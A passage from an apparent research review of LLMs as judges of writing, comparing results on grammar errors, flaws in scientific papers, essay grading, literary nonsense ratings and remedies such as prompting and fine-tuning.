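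The two best models beat the average both at flagging errors and at accepting correct sentences. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct sentences, while Claude Fable 5 flagged 72% and accepted 62%. Changing the threshold for flagging a sentence improves one rate but worsens the other, so these models must be better than average at telling errors from correct sentences.

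The main score is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. Of the 53 models, 29 scored zero or less. Burkert and colleagues also gave five models 541 easier sentences:

| | MCC, easier sentences | MCC, hardest sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
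| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | -0.16 |

On a test with equal numbers of correct and incorrect sentences, an MCC of 0.94 means about 97% of the answers are right. Burkert and colleagues describe the easier sentences as typical errors that weren't chosen to be hard for models. But they left out every sentence that more than one of the five original models got wrong, which makes this set easier than the linguists' sentences as a whole. A model's score on everyday text probably lies between the two columns, and closer to the first if most everyday errors are typical ones.

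So models can notice some errors in sentences, but their performance falls steeply as the errors become harder. Even within the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.51 on sentences that two of the original models had gotten wrong and -0.03 on those that four or five had gotten wrong.

The models' answers also varied from run to run. When Burkert and colleagues ran the models three times at their default settings, a model's best and worst accuracy in a language typically differed by 22 percentage points, about twice the gap they would expect from chance alone with 100 sentences. A model that checks a text once could therefore miss an error that it would flag on another run.

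### Errors in scientific papers

A grammar test gives the model the sentence to check. A judge of a scientific paper also has to find the error, often by comparing passages that are pages apart.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 713 copies of machine-learning papers, each altered so that one of the paper's main claims no longer held. GPT-5 altered 265 copies and Gemini 2.5 Pro altered 448, including some of the same papers. One paper is about reviewers who secretly agree to review each other's work. In the original, bidding for a paper doubles a reviewer's match score, but in the altered version it adds only 0.1. Bids then have much less influence, so the claim that colluding reviewers can get up to 30% of the papers they want no longer follows.

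Five models from 2025 had to quote up to ten passages containing serious errors, most serious first. In the paper about reviewers, Grok 4 listed the altered formula sixth, and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed four unrelated passages. The table shows how often each model's list included the inserted error.

| | Average number of passages | Error in first place | Error in top three | Error in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
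| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 9% | 19% | 39% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 7.7 | 6% | 16% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8 | 9% | 16% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 | 5% | 13% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.8 | 7% | 16% | 20% |

GPT-5 found almost twice as many of the inserted errors as Gemini 2.5 Pro when each model's top ten passages were counted, but its lead was small when only the top three were counted. Much of the difference arose because Gemini 2.5 Pro usually stopped after four passages. On average, each model listed between 19 and 25 passages for every inserted error it found. GPT-5's higher total may therefore be due more to a lower threshold for listing passages than to a better ability to tell errors from correct text.

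The test can't settle this because it included no unaltered papers, which would show how many passages each model lists when nobody has inserted an error. Some of the other passages may also contain real mistakes that were already in the original papers.

The low scores partly reflect how Xi and colleagues chose the errors. They first asked the model that had inserted an error whether it was too easy, then had the same model look for it, and kept only the errors it failed to find. The results of that search show which errors are harder:

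| Type of error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | 63% | 44% |
| Error in an algorithm or proof | 53% | 61% |
| Incorrect or incomplete analysis | 34% | 33% |

Each model was looking for its own errors, so the columns are not a fair comparison of the two. But both had the most trouble with incorrect or incomplete analysis. Unlike checking a proof line by line, noticing an incomplete analysis may require thinking of something the paper leaves out. The models that gave feedback on damaged stories had similar trouble with a deleted sentence.

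When GPT-5 searched again in the main test, it found 31% of its own errors that it had missed the first time. The main test used a more generous matching rule and gave the models a PDF instead of the source file, so it wasn't an exact repeat of the first test. Still, some of the original misses were probably due to chance.

#### Reviewers that were not told to look for errors

People often ask a model for a general review without telling it to search for errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Pixtral Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 55 conference submissions with 145 inserted errors. Each error contradicted something else in the submission, so a careful reader could find it. A review got credit for an error only if it identified both where the error was and what was wrong.

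With an ordinary request for a review, the models caught 12.1% of the errors. The table shows some of the results for reviews based on the text without the figures:

| Error | Caught by Pixtral Large | Caught by Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| A p-value that doesn't support the claim | 67% | 28% |
| A number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| A trend in the wrong direction | 0% | 0% |
| All types | 18% | 11% |

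A judge can sometimes spot an invalid p-value from a single sentence, as in "significantly outperforms the baseline (p = 0.08)", where the usual cutoff is 0.05. To catch a reversed trend, the judge has to compare the sentence with a table or another passage. This difference probably explains much of the pattern. It also matters for fiction, because "And so Alice flourished" is odd only in light of an earlier sentence.

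Pixtral Large's lead is less certain because the model also proposed the errors and judged whether each review had caught them. It may have been more likely to credit reviews that resembled its own reasoning. Alharbi checked 63 of these judgments by hand and found that 92% were right.

A model might notice an error but leave it out of its review because other problems seem more important. Telling the models to cross-check claims raised the catch rate to 22.2%, so they could find some of the errors they had left out, but they still missed the other 78%.

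The models also barely distinguished between weak and strong papers when they scored unaltered submissions. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10, borderline submissions 5.4 and clear acceptances 6.8. Both models, working from the text alone, gave each group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Leniency alone doesn't explain this, because a lenient reviewer would still score the weak papers below the strong ones.

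Neither study reports how many of the inserted errors human reviewers would have found. Xi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experts missed major errors too, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that a model is worse than a person.

### Judges that are too strict

If leniency were built into language models, they would flag too little on most tasks. Some do the opposite.

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, had people and models mark unsupported claims in short promotional summaries of hotels. Two sets of human annotations contained 320 and 315 flags. On the same summaries, GPT-4o made 556, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 made 178. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, made very few, but most were accurate.

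GPT-4o's threshold also changes with the task, as its many flags in translations and few in propaganda showed.

Schmidtová and colleagues conclude that no model agreed with the human annotators as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but their own figures are less clear. On the shorter hotel descriptions, counting any overlap as a match, GPT-4o had F1 scores of 27 and 29 against the two sets of human annotations, which had an F1 of 28 with each other. Matching these annotations is a weak achievement, though, because only 24% of the annotators passed the attention checks, and experts from the hotel company found no actual error in 32 of the 60 human flags they examined.

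Models can also be harsher than teachers. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open models with human graders on three collections of essays. The models were harshest on essays by people learning English. On a five-point scale, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored these essays about one point lower than the human graders did for grammar, but almost the same for cohesion.

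| | Average difference from human score | Agreement | Agreement without the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | -1.04 | 0.20 | about 0.49 |
| Spelling, punctuation and other conventions | -1.05 | 0.22 | about 0.52 |
| Cohesion | -0.12 | 0.57 | about 0.58 |

Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement, with 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance-level agreement. It falls if two graders rank the essays differently or if one is stricter. The last column estimates what kappa would be if the model's average score matched the human average. We calculate this from the published spread of each set of scores, leaving out the part of the formula that comes from the difference in averages.

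By this estimate, the model was only a little worse at ranking essays for grammar than for cohesion. Most of its apparent weakness on grammar came from stricter grading, and adding a point to every grammar score would remove much of it. Kucia and colleagues suggest that human graders lower their expectations for learners, while the models, which didn't have the students' ages or backgrounds, may have applied a native speaker's standard.

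Giving an essay a low grammar score is also much easier than listing its errors. A model could mark down every learner's essay without being able to identify a single mistake, so harsh grading is evidence of how strict the model is, but little evidence of whether it can find particular errors.

### Strengths and weaknesses in peer reviews

Reviews of scientific papers usually have separate sections for strengths and weaknesses, so a reviewer's praise and criticism can be compared. Li (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, counted the distinct concepts in each section. For good papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference, GPT-4o's strengths sections contained about 16% more concepts than those of human reviewers, while its weaknesses sections contained about 59% fewer.

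This is partly because strengths are easier to write about. A paper's introduction normally lists its contributions, so a model can restate them as strengths, but few papers list their mistakes. The count also doesn't show whether any of the criticisms were correct.

GPT-4o's reviews changed little with the quality of the paper. Its reviews of weak papers contained only 5.7% more concepts than its reviews of good ones, compared with 50% more for human reviews. GPT-5.2 likewise marked about as many errors in good literary translations as in bad ones.

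Models and people also criticize different things. According to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), most models matched human reviewers more closely in what they praised than in what they criticized. Human reviewers often criticized the organization, writing quality or flow of the argument, and the models gave these less weight. Several models' criticisms focused more on whether others could reproduce the work.

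In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), models complained especially often about weak comparisons with existing methods, and human reviewers about missing analysis of computing costs. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that people were more critical of a lack of novelty than models were.

These differences may be a matter of priorities. A model that writes about reproducibility instead of a muddled argument may have detected the muddle and ranked it as less important, or may have missed it. We can't tell which from the topics of the reviews without an answer key for each paper.

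Models are therefore better at recognizing good work than bad on only some tasks. The pattern fits the judges of programming feedback and GPT-4o's peer reviews, but not GPT-4o's treatment of the hotel summaries or the harsh grading of grammar. The more consistent finding is that both strict and lenient judges have trouble telling flawed work from sound work when the flaws are hard to spot.

Even where the claim holds, it doesn't explain why GPT-5 found novel expressions more easily than awkward ones in the close-reading study. A judge that accepts nearly every comment can accept 96% of the valid ones. But finding a novel expression requires picking a few phrases out of a whole passage, just as finding a flaw does.

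## Why might a model overlook what a reader trips over?

In the close-reading study, GPT-5 found novel expressions much more reliably than non-pragmatic ones. Much of that gap may be because non-pragmatic expressions were rarer, and noisy labels may have lowered both scores. The rest of the gap has at least five possible explanations, each of which predicts different mistakes.

### A blind spot shared by writer and judge

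In the first version of their study, Saakyan and colleagues noticed that open models produced more non-pragmatic expressions when the models' wording was more unusual. They suggested this may happen because the models fail to recognize such expressions. A model that can't detect that "And so Alice flourished" doesn't follow from the preceding text has no basis for avoiding the sentence in its own writing or flagging it in someone else's.

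If this explanation is right, the models that write the most misfits should be the worst at finding them, but the study's results don't show that. In the follow-up, the same four writers rated passages by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. GPT-5 wrote more than three times as many non-pragmatic expressions, yet the two models did about equally well as judges. Five passages from each model is a very small sample, but the evidence for the explanation is also thin, because the link between unusual wording and misfits was found in OLMo and OLMo-2, while the judges with low scores were GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

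Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, compared the two roles directly. They gave 14 models the same material twice, once to produce appropriate language and once to judge it. There were three tasks:

- **False assumptions.** The question "How old is the current king of France?" assumes that there is a king. A good answer has to reject the assumption, and a judge has to decide whether a given answer does so.
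- **Word choice.** People normally write "the sun" and not "a sun". The writer picks one of two words to complete a German sentence, and the judge decides whether a completed sentence is appropriate.
- **Deduction.** The writer fills in a missing colour so that a conclusion follows from some statements, and the judge decides whether a finished conclusion follows.

Many of the models were better at judging answers than at writing them. On one set of questions containing false assumptions, Mistral-7B rejected the assumption in only 2% of its own answers but judged more than 30% of answers correctly. However, this comparison favours judging, because the judging prompt stated the false assumption, while a model writing an answer had to detect it without help.

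The strongest models reversed the pattern on word choice. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right word every time, but judged only 86% and 82% of the completed sentences correctly. Being able to avoid a mistake didn't guarantee that they could judge one, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a shared blind spot.

Sieker and Zarrieß also checked whether models went wrong on the same items in both roles. GPT-4o's results depend on the task:

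| | Wrote it correctly after judging it correctly | Wrote it correctly after judging it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| False assumptions, invented scenarios | 97% | 3% |
| False assumptions, political claims | 61% | 5% |
| Word choice | 64% | 100% |
| Deduction | 92% | 14% |

("After" is only a label here, since the two tests were separate.) On false assumptions and deduction, GPT-4o failed at writing and judging on mostly the same items. This partly supports a shared blind spot, though hard items would cause failures in both tasks even if the two abilities were unrelated. On word choice, it wrote correctly on every item it misjudged.

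These are narrow tasks with short answers, and none involves literary prose. They also specify which sentence to assess, so the judge doesn't have to search the text as a close reader does.

This explanation has a more basic problem. Saakyan and colleagues offered it as a reason why models write misfits, and it assumes that models can't recognize them but doesn't explain why. We need a cause that affects the model as a judge, such as the text it learned from or the way it uses context.

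### Mistakes that look normal

A language model learns largely by predicting which words come next in existing text. If many people make the same mistake, the model learns to predict it. Burkert and colleagues argue that a model trained this way will accept common errors as normal, including those that native speakers make. They describe a model that writes Finnish like a native speaker but accepts a suffix with the wrong kind of vowel, "a mistake a child would catch".

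If this explanation is right, a model will miss an error more often when the error is common in its training text. The models' results on the M-GATE grammar test are consistent with this but don't establish it. The linguists selected sentences that models had already misjudged, and a model can misjudge a sentence because the error is common, the rule is obscure or the model has seen little of the language. Burkert and colleagues report that translation quality rises steeply with a language's share of web text (a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of that share). So more text makes a model better at using a language, and it would be useful to know whether it also makes the model more likely to miss that language's common errors.

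Researchers could use OLMo-2, whose training data is public, to test whether a model overlooks errors because they were common in its training. They could count how often each error occurs in the data, then check whether the model accepts the common ones more readily than equally serious rare ones.

The explanation doesn't fit the flaws that writers marked in fiction very well. One phrase they rejected, "temporary existence spelled out in vanishing footprints", is not a common mistake. In OLMo-2's passages, a judge that just flagged unfamiliar wording would even have had some success at finding the flaws.

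The model that criticized the paragraph about the office worker objected only to clichés and purple prose. This is a second difficulty, because clichés are common by definition and so ought to be the flaws that models miss most. A model can evidently learn that people disapprove of a phrase they use constantly, perhaps because its training text also includes advice on writing.

### A meaning for every phrase

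*Probabilistische Intuition* (Bajohr, 2026) discusses a 2023 blog post, written wholly or mostly by a language model, that tries to explain a line from a 1978 panel of the comic strip *Nancy*. In the panel, Sluggo, who appears to have found work in a fishing-tackle shop, holds up a tin of bait and says in a thick Bronx accent, "They pay me in woims." The post misses that "woims" means "worms". It suggests that the word might be an in-joke from Reddit or a blend of "warm" and "coins", and it cites Umberto Eco on how ambiguity lets readers supply their own meanings.

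This is a single anecdote about an old model, but it illustrates the third explanation. A reader who can't make sense of a phrase may conclude that the phrase is at fault, but a model that can find an interpretation for almost anything may never reach that conclusion. If this explanation is right, models should be too generous to nonsense, especially when it resembles literature, because literary text gives them more ways to justify an odd phrase.

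#### Heilig's experiment

The best recent evidence comes from Christoph Heilig of Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. He asked OpenAI's models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, to rate short texts out of 10 for literary quality, according to *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, an AFP report in The Star. He started with a plain text: "The man walked down the street. It was raining ..." He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions using words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon.

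One of the most extreme versions includes the phrase "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models rated this kind of text highly, and consistently higher than the plain version, even with reasoning turned on. Adding nonsense to an argument also changed its rating, sometimes up and sometimes down.

Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. Afterwards, GPT began to call some of the test phrases a "literary experiment", and Heilig suspects that someone at OpenAI had modified the chatbot to recognize them. If so, later results with the same phrases would be weak evidence of how the model treats nonsense in general, so anyone repeating the experiment would need new phrases.

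Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge, who was not involved, agrees that such phrases can "short circuit" a model's judgement, but doubts that people are very different. His objection matters here because the question is how models differ from human readers, and AFP's account includes no human ratings of the same texts. Plenty of people might give the rain and the surveillance camera a low score for literary quality. A rating out of 10 also combines several qualities, so a model could give a sentence eight points for vocabulary and rhythm even if it could identify the sentence as meaningless.

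#### Pseudo-profound statements

*Large Language Models are biased to overestimate profoundness* (Herrera-Berg, Vergara Browne and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's ratings with people's for sentences that sound deep but have no clear meaning, such as "Consciousness is the growth of coherence, and of us." In an earlier experiment by other researchers, 198 people had rated 30 such sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). Their average rating was 2.56, while GPT-4's was 3.70.

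GPT-4 also rated ordinary and motivational sentences higher than people did, by a similar amount. Its ratings are therefore better evidence that it rates sentences generously in general than that it overrates nonsense in particular. Several smaller models, however, did overrate pseudo-profound sentences more than the other kinds.

The human ratings partly support Shevlin. On this scale, 2 means "somewhat profound" and 3 means "fairly profound", so people on average also saw some depth in these sentences.

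Herrera-Berg and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences contributes to the bias. Llama 2 gave higher ratings after such training, but they rose for every kind of sentence, and a comparison of one pair of models is weak evidence.

Telling GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't change its ratings. Giving it one or three worked examples lowered its ratings of the pseudo-profound sentences to about the human level but didn't change its other ratings. In the close-reading study, about 15 examples made little difference to the F1 scores. A few examples can show a model where nonsense belongs on a scale, but showing it how to find a misfit in a passage may be much harder.

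#### Does this happen in close reading?

One of the misfits in the close-reading study is GPT-5's line that somebody "said the morning blessings in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". The phrase is grammatical and vivid, and a determined reader could defend it, perhaps as describing piety so intense that even the furniture feels awkward. A judge that settles for such a reading would not list the phrase as a flaw and might even list it as a novel expression.

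Saakyan and colleagues' data could show whether models mistake misfits for originality. The writers judged only about 5% of the phrases they marked as novel to be misfits, or "non-pragmatic". If they judged a much larger share of the phrases GPT-5 listed as novel to be misfits, that would be strong evidence that models make this mistake.

Some evidence from other texts suggests that models are not always too generous. GPT-5.2 marked many of the literary translators' most admired solutions as errors, which a judge that found a good meaning in everything would not do. Models may be generous when asked about literary quality and severe when asked about errors. Because the close-reading prompt included a request for problems, excessive generosity is a less natural explanation for the misses there than for Heilig's ratings.

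### Striking phrases and quiet misfits

The simile comparing a pine bough to "the severed hand of a giant" stands out in any context, but "And so Alice flourished" is odd only when read with an earlier sentence. That may be why models do better with novel expressions, which can often be recognized from the phrase alone, than with misfits, which require comparing two passages.

Comparing expressions with each other is a much bigger search than assessing each one alone. A judge that assesses 50 expressions one at a time makes 50 decisions, but comparing each of them with all the others means considering 1,225 pairs. Few readers or models would go through every pair, so a judge that doesn't know which pair matters can easily miss it.

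Results from other kinds of text fit this well. Models reviewing scientific papers caught some invalid p-values but no reversed trends. Models giving feedback on damaged stories handled garbled wording better than sentences in the wrong order.

#### What a judge has to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, studied a related problem by changing what a judge saw while keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. In one example, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieves three passages and answers that they don't contain the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

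Even a careful reader could not have found that mistake from the answer alone, so using a better model helped little. Three models, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4.8, judged 1,100 factual claims. Without the source document, their balanced accuracy was 57% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. With the document, it was 78% to 80%.

The wrong kind of context could make a judge worse. Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check sentences from news summaries, sometimes with the original article and sometimes with a correct summary written by a person:

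| What the judge saw with the summary | Errors found | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% |
| The article | 84% | 31% |
| The human-written summary | About 95% | 85% |
| Both | 93% | 70% |

Giving the judge the article helped mainly by preventing false alarms. Adding the human-written summary undid most of this benefit, probably because the judge treated anything missing from the summary as unsupported. Kumar and colleagues, however, found that a reference helped on questions with a single right answer. Fiction is much more like the summary, since it can be written well in many ways. An editor who gives a judge an example paragraph for comparison may therefore get complaints about harmless differences.

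#### How much of this applies to prose

Most of these results don't apply directly to the close-reading study, because the judges there saw the same 400-word passage as the writers, including whatever made a phrase fit badly. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. After seeing the source, their judges found 21 percentage points more of the errors whose evidence lay entirely outside the text, but 10 points fewer of those whose evidence lay entirely inside it. The drop appeared mostly in translations from English into other languages.

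The length of the passage is also unlikely to be the main problem. Hiding the right source among ten irrelevant documents reduced recall, the share of errors found, by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The choice of sentences mattered a great deal. Showing only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text, preserved 98% of the recall. Removing those sentences and keeping the rest of the source produced nearly three times as many false alarms.

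The results apply more directly to a writer who gives a judge one chapter of a novel. That chapter may not show that a character died two chapters ago, or that an odd phrase repeats a joke from the opening. Acting on criticism from such a judge can make the writing worse. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, models revised answers that had to meet a list of requirements. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70% when the feedback came from a judge that hadn't been given the list, but rose to 87% when the models were only told to revise.

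#### Two difficulties

Novelty can also depend on context, as it did for the insult in the story about a date. Saakyan and colleagues give other examples, including "knowing that he wouldn't", which a writer admired for its sudden honesty about a character. The explanation holds only if most novel expressions are easier to spot than these.

This explanation also can't account for flaws that are visible in the phrase itself. About 40% of the rejected expressions in the main study made no sense even on their own, according to at least one writer. If GPT-5 had found all of these and none of the rest, it would have had to return around 27 quotations per passage to get an F1 as low as it did. More likely, GPT-5 missed many expressions whose flaws were visible without context.

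GPT-5 can combine separate statements. It answered every question correctly in Sieker and Zarrieß's deduction task, both when writing and when judging. But those questions contained only the statements needed to answer them. If context is what makes close reading hard for models, the hard part is probably choosing which sentences to compare.

### More ways to fail than to succeed

Good phrases may resemble one another more than bad ones do. Tolstoy makes a similar claim about families at the start of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike and every unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. If the same is true of phrases, a judge could learn to recognize good ones from fewer examples, and a single instruction would describe good phrases better than bad ones. Applying this idea to close reading is a conjecture, and the existing evidence can only suggest whether it is plausible.

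The examples of non-pragmatic expressions include a contradiction ("Alice felt great" followed by "Despite being sad"), a mixed metaphor and a badly punctuated sentence, which have little in common except that a reader would object to them.

But the writers' favourite phrases also vary. One writer liked the rhythm of the numbers in a sentence about "antique thirty-foot oak beams". Another chose "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers" for its physical metaphor and its hint of what was coming. These merits are not obviously more alike than flaws such as a contradiction and a mixed metaphor.

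If the variety of flaws were the main obstacle, asking a model about one type at a time should help. In the slop study, GPT-5 looked for one type at a time and still matched few of the editors' marks. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because the texts were news articles and the categories were quite broad.

### Do a judge's reasons match its scores?

*What is Good?* (Moëll, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that asking models why they accept or reject a phrase would settle the question. Moëll had DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, evaluate 30 texts ranging from Toni Morrison's *Beloved* to anonymous forum posts. When the model praised a text, it often mentioned precise vocabulary and word choice.

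Moëll then damaged five famous literary passages in different ways and had the model score them again. A second model, Qwen's QwQ, scored them once. The table shows how many points out of 10 the passages lost on average.

| Change | DeepSeek R1 | QwQ |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Sentences made short and uniform | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Author's voice made generic | 2.34 | 4.50 |
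| Sentence structure simplified | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Simplifying the vocabulary changed both models' scores the least, even though DeepSeek R1 praised word choice. Moëll takes this as a sign that R1's stated reasons don't fully match what determines its scores.

Some changes were larger than others, though. The simplified opening of *Beloved* replaces "spiteful" with "mean" and "venom" with "anger", while a change of voice or structure can require rewriting every sentence. Human readers might also consider two plainer words a small loss, and the study has no human scores for comparison. Another possible cause is that the model recognized the book. DeepSeek R1 named the author or work for four of the five literary texts in the first part of the study, so it may have known it was reading Morrison despite the changed words.

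If the pattern holds for less famous texts, it would help explain why a score can be a poor guide to local problems. One badly chosen word leaves a passage's structure and voice intact, so the score would hardly change.

The results are also weak evidence against the idea that merits are alike, because different qualities made different passages good, at least for this model. Virginia Woolf's passage lost 5.7 points when its voice was made generic, while George Orwell's lost only 0.4. F. Scott Fitzgerald's lost the most when its sentence structure was simplified.

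### Which explanation has the most support?

The best-supported explanation is that models have difficulty comparing a phrase with its context. The evidence is that the same pattern appears in stories and scientific papers. This doesn't explain why models overlook phrases that make no sense by themselves, though they may miss some of those because they are too generous to literary language. Heilig's experiment is direct evidence of such generosity in fairly recent models, but the models also readily criticize good translations, which suggests that their generosity depends on the question they are asked.

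The third most convincing explanation is that common mistakes look normal to a model. This is plausible for grammar, but it doesn't fit well with the unusual phrases that the writers rejected. A shared blind spot is less convincing because the strongest models can write correctly and still judge wrongly, and one of the other explanations would still have to account for the blind spot. The greater variety of flaws comes last because nobody has yet tested that explanation on this problem.

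A better test would change one thing at a time in passages that professional writers had already approved. For example, "And so Alice flourished" could follow a sentence saying that her life had become full and happy in one version, and sad and dull in the other. A judge that flags the phrase only in the second version must be using the context. Other pairs could vary how literary the faulty phrase sounds, how often its wording occurs in OLMo-2's training data, or whether the judge wrote it.

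Each passage would contain equal numbers of inserted flaws and inserted good phrases, so a difference in base rates could not produce the gap. Judges would first search the passage freely and then answer a question about the particular phrase. Professional writers would do the same for comparison.

| Explanation | When the judge should miss more flaws | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The conflicting sentence is far away | Pointing to both sentences |
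| Generosity | The phrase sounds literary | Asking what the phrase literally means |
| Familiarity | The faulty wording is common in the training data | Stating the rule it breaks |
| Variety | The passages contain many types of flaw | Naming the type to look for |
| Shared blind spot | The judge wrote the phrase itself | Using a different model as the judge |

The most informative cases would be flaws that a model misses when searching a text but recognizes when asked about the two sentences involved. If most misses are of this kind, the model can recognize such flaws but fails to locate them. If it still calls the wording acceptable when shown both sentences, better searching won't help.

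## Do better prompts, training or panels of judges help?

A stricter judge usually catches more flaws but also raises more false alarms. A remedy improves detection if it raises either precision or recall without lowering the other. To check this, researchers need text in which people have marked the flaws, and several tests of remedies didn't use such text.

### Prompts

The easiest remedy to try is a stricter instruction. Overton describes a small test of this in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, a University of Idaho blog post. Four models labelled 400 texts as positive, neutral or negative and explained their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS then rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, such as fluency and coherence. When Overton added three lines telling the judge to be harsh but fair, the average rating fell by 0.15 to 0.25 points, depending on which model had written the explanations.

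The ratings also became more spread out, which Overton sees as an improvement. But no person rated the explanations, so there is no evidence that the harsh prompt made the judge more accurate as well as stricter. We can't tell whether the worst explanations lost the most points, and the new ranking gives some reason to doubt it. GPT-OSS's own explanations fell from almost level with the best to last place, below those of Gemma 3, which Overton had included as a weak model for comparison. More than half of that drop came from coherence alone.

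Longer prompts can help on some tasks. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports that extra guidance, such as examples of how to judge, improved most models with at least 14 billion parameters, but most smaller models couldn't use it. Its tests covered basic quality and security. Worked examples helped little in the close-reading and slop studies.

#### Asking which text is worse

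*GRP* (Song, Zheng and Luo, 2025) tested Goal-Reversed Prompting, which asks judges which of two answers is worse instead of the usual question of which is better. The test used 350 pairs of answers about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it was right both times.

| | Asked which is better | Asked which is worse |
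|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.1% | 59.4% |

These gains can't come from stricter judging, because the judge has to choose one of two answers. They may not come from better detection either, since ties counted as wrong and the reversed prompt offered only two verdicts. Song and colleagues took the original verdicts for Claude, which gained the most, from an earlier study. If that study's prompt allowed ties, removing the option would explain some of the improvement.

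Song and colleagues did not test whether the method can find flaws in prose. The method also needs two texts, so a writer with a single draft would have to supply an alternative to each doubtful sentence.

#### One question per type of fault

Shaib and colleagues tested separate questions on prose by having GPT-5 look for one type of problem at a time. It made many more marks than the editors did. Its precision was about the same as with a single prompt for every type, and its recall was lower. The two tests are not strictly comparable, because the human marks were about four times as long in one as in the other, but the results show no sign that separate questions improved detection.

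Some of GPT-5's extra marks may have been passages it quoted to support a favourable verdict, which the scoring would have treated as flags. Shaib and colleagues counted the most common phrases in its explanations, which included "the article stays focused" (56 times) and "no clear factual inaccuracies" (49 times). Asking for a yes or no before any quotation might avoid this problem.

A prompt that listed types of problem did get better results in the story-feedback study, but it also produced much longer feedback.

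### Training on marked text

Training worked better than prompting in the slop study. Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, an open model, on the editors' marks and on LAMP, a collection of AI-written paragraphs that professional writers had edited. They left out LAMP's creative writing and added a short explanation of each problem, written by another model, to the training data.

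| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without examples | 14% | 11% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, main results | 32% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, appendix | 33% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, only texts with human marks | 48% | 22% |

The trained model had about twice GPT-5's precision and, in the main results, nearly three times its recall. Because both were higher, it must have done more than flag more text.

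The size of the gain is less certain. The recall reported in the appendix is lower, but still twice GPT-5's. The scoring formula's bonus for texts that nobody marked may also have favoured the trained model, Qwen. It was trained on examples of when to mark nothing, and it marked nothing in 44% of the texts. GPT-5 was only told to extract spans.

The appendix figures probably don't include this bonus, since precision rises from 33% to 48% when the texts without human marks are left out. That rise implies that nearly a third of what Qwen marked was in those texts. An editor using Qwen would still have to discard most of its suggestions.

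#### Why training failed in the close-reading study

In the close-reading study, fine-tuned models did worse than GPT-5 and the other large models. Three of the fine-tuned models were about the same size as the Qwen model, so size alone can't explain why the results differ.

One reason is that GPT-5 was much easier to beat on slop, where it was barely better than chance at choosing the same words as the editors. In the close-reading study, it did several times better than chance.

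The labels were probably easier to learn too. The same three editors marked all the texts in the main slop data, so a model could learn their habits in training and use them in the test. In the close-reading study, a model trained on one group of writers' labels would often have been tested against another group's standards. Training on two editors' marks and testing on the third's would show how much of Qwen's success came from learning personal habits.

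The flaws also differ. Repetition, padding and stock phrases leave traces in the wording that a small model can learn. Shaib and colleagues found that even a simple statistical model could detect some of these traces using only grammatical features, such as the number of conjunctions. Given one text that an editor called slop and one that an editor did not, it ranked them correctly 64% to 68% of the time. Grammatical features would not reveal that "And so Alice flourished" contradicts an earlier sentence.

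Finally, the slop model had the LAMP edits as extra training data, while the models in the close-reading study had a few hundred examples of awkward phrases.

### Training on preferences

A reward model learns to score whole texts, so it doesn't need marked spans. For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, which came out in April 2025, Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on LAMP. Each of its 1,282 items has an AI-written draft, an expert's edited version and a quality score from 1 to 10 for both. The researchers assumed that the edited version was better, and turned 1,000 of the items into two kinds of exercise:

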